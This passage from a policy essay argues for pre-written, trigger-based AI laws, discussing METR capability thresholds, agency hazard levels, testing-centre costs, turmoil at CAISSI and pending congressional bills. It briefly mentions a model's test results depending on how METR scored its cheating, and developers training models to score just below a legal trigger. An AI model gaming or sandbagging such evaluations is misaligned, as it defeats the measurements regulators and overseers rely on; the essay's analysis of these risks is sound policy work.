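where T is the doubling time and L is the time from the trigger to a working remedy. If the legislature still has to pass a law and an agency has to hire inspectors, L might be two years, and the trigger would have to be about 50 minutes. At that level most people would see no danger, so the law would probably fail. If the law already exists and developers need six months to comply, the trigger can be about 15 hours. Preparation therefore lets a government wait for much better evidence before it imposes any burden.

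The rule would also have to define the measurement. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were above or below 15 hours depending on how METR scored cheating, so the scoring method would determine whether the rule applied to that model. The legislature would have to specify how to score cheating, who runs the test, how often they run it, and what happens if nobody can get a valid result. If the duty applied in that last case too, a company couldn't avoid it by making its model hard to test.

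Developers might train models to score just below a stated trigger. The trigger might also be set too high, because the danger level is a guess. If serious danger began at 20 hours instead of 40, the remedy would arrive more than four months late. The legislature could add a margin for error, or let an agency lower the trigger if the agency publishes its evidence.

The closest existing American example is in Executive Order 14409, but its test is classified and a model that meets the standard faces only a voluntary review. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a stronger proposal from Senator Mark Kelly. Federal agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, much as laboratories follow stricter rules for handling more dangerous germs.

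Kornbluh would also have Congress write default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. This would directly counter drift, because delay would no longer leave things as they are. But legislators can postpone a default too, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI systems.

### Whether anyone would use the capacity

A reader of Bullock (2026), a short restatement of the case for optionality, commented that the harder problem is deciding when to use the option. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance, over ten years, of an AI disaster that costs $1 trillion, and a well-funded testing centre would let the government prevent a tenth of the damage. The centre would save an expected $5 billion and, at $84 million a year, cost $840 million over the ten years. But if the government would act on the centre's warnings only one time in ten, the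 expected saving falls to $500 million, which is less than the centre costs.

Winter and Bullock respond to the worry about waste by arguing that, given the stakes, even a 95 percent chance of wasting the money would be acceptable. That is a good answer if the money is wasted because the danger never appears, but a weaker one if the danger appears and officials ignore their own experts. Stating in advance what would trigger action would help in the second case, because officials would make part of the decision at a calmer time.

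### Who controls the experts

Winter and Bullock also consider the objection that regulators who are given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They can't rule out abuse, but they reply that most of their measures concern information, testing and hiring, which are hard to use against anyone. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. As an example of the danger, they cite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company over a contract. They rely on elected officials (in the United States, Congress and the White House) to oversee the powers that agencies do get.

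Events at CAISSI have made that reply less reassuring. The centre's director was hired and fired within days in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had informally taken over some of the supervision. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there.

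Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right. But when the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone is interfering, and White House oversight can't prevent interference by the White House itself. A legal duty to publish results, with exceptions for details that would help attackers, would address the risk of interference more directly than a larger budget.

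Kornbluh argues that the problem would exist under any president, because the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties into law and let citizens and state attorneys general enforce them. That would make the rules harder to capture, but also harder to correct.

### Who gains from waiting

Avoiding regulation now also suits developers, whatever the government builds in the meantime. If the new duties never come, companies will have given up little, and they may by then be richer and better able to resist. Winter and Bullock reply that sweeping measures, such as a treaty banning frontier development, have no realistic chance of passing soon, so people who want them should support optionality and keep campaigning for more. Bullock adds that companies may benefit too, because a competent government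 could respond to public alarm with targeted rules instead of crude ones.

Hiring more experts now and regulating later is a reasonable plan, but it assumes that a government will be able to regulate when it needs to. Experts can tell Congress that a model is dangerous, and Congress can still take years to act. If the political decision is the longest part of the delay in correcting a policy, hiring more experts will shorten that delay only a little. Passing laws now that impose duties on developers only if a specified condition is met would shorten it much more, and would cost developers little unless that happened.

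Congress has several bills it could use. In July, Obernolte and a bipartisan group proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would create a national system of transparency, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kornbluh says a more recent bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would go further by having government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. So far the states have adopted more of these measures than Congress has, mainly through reporting requirements and Illinois's audits.
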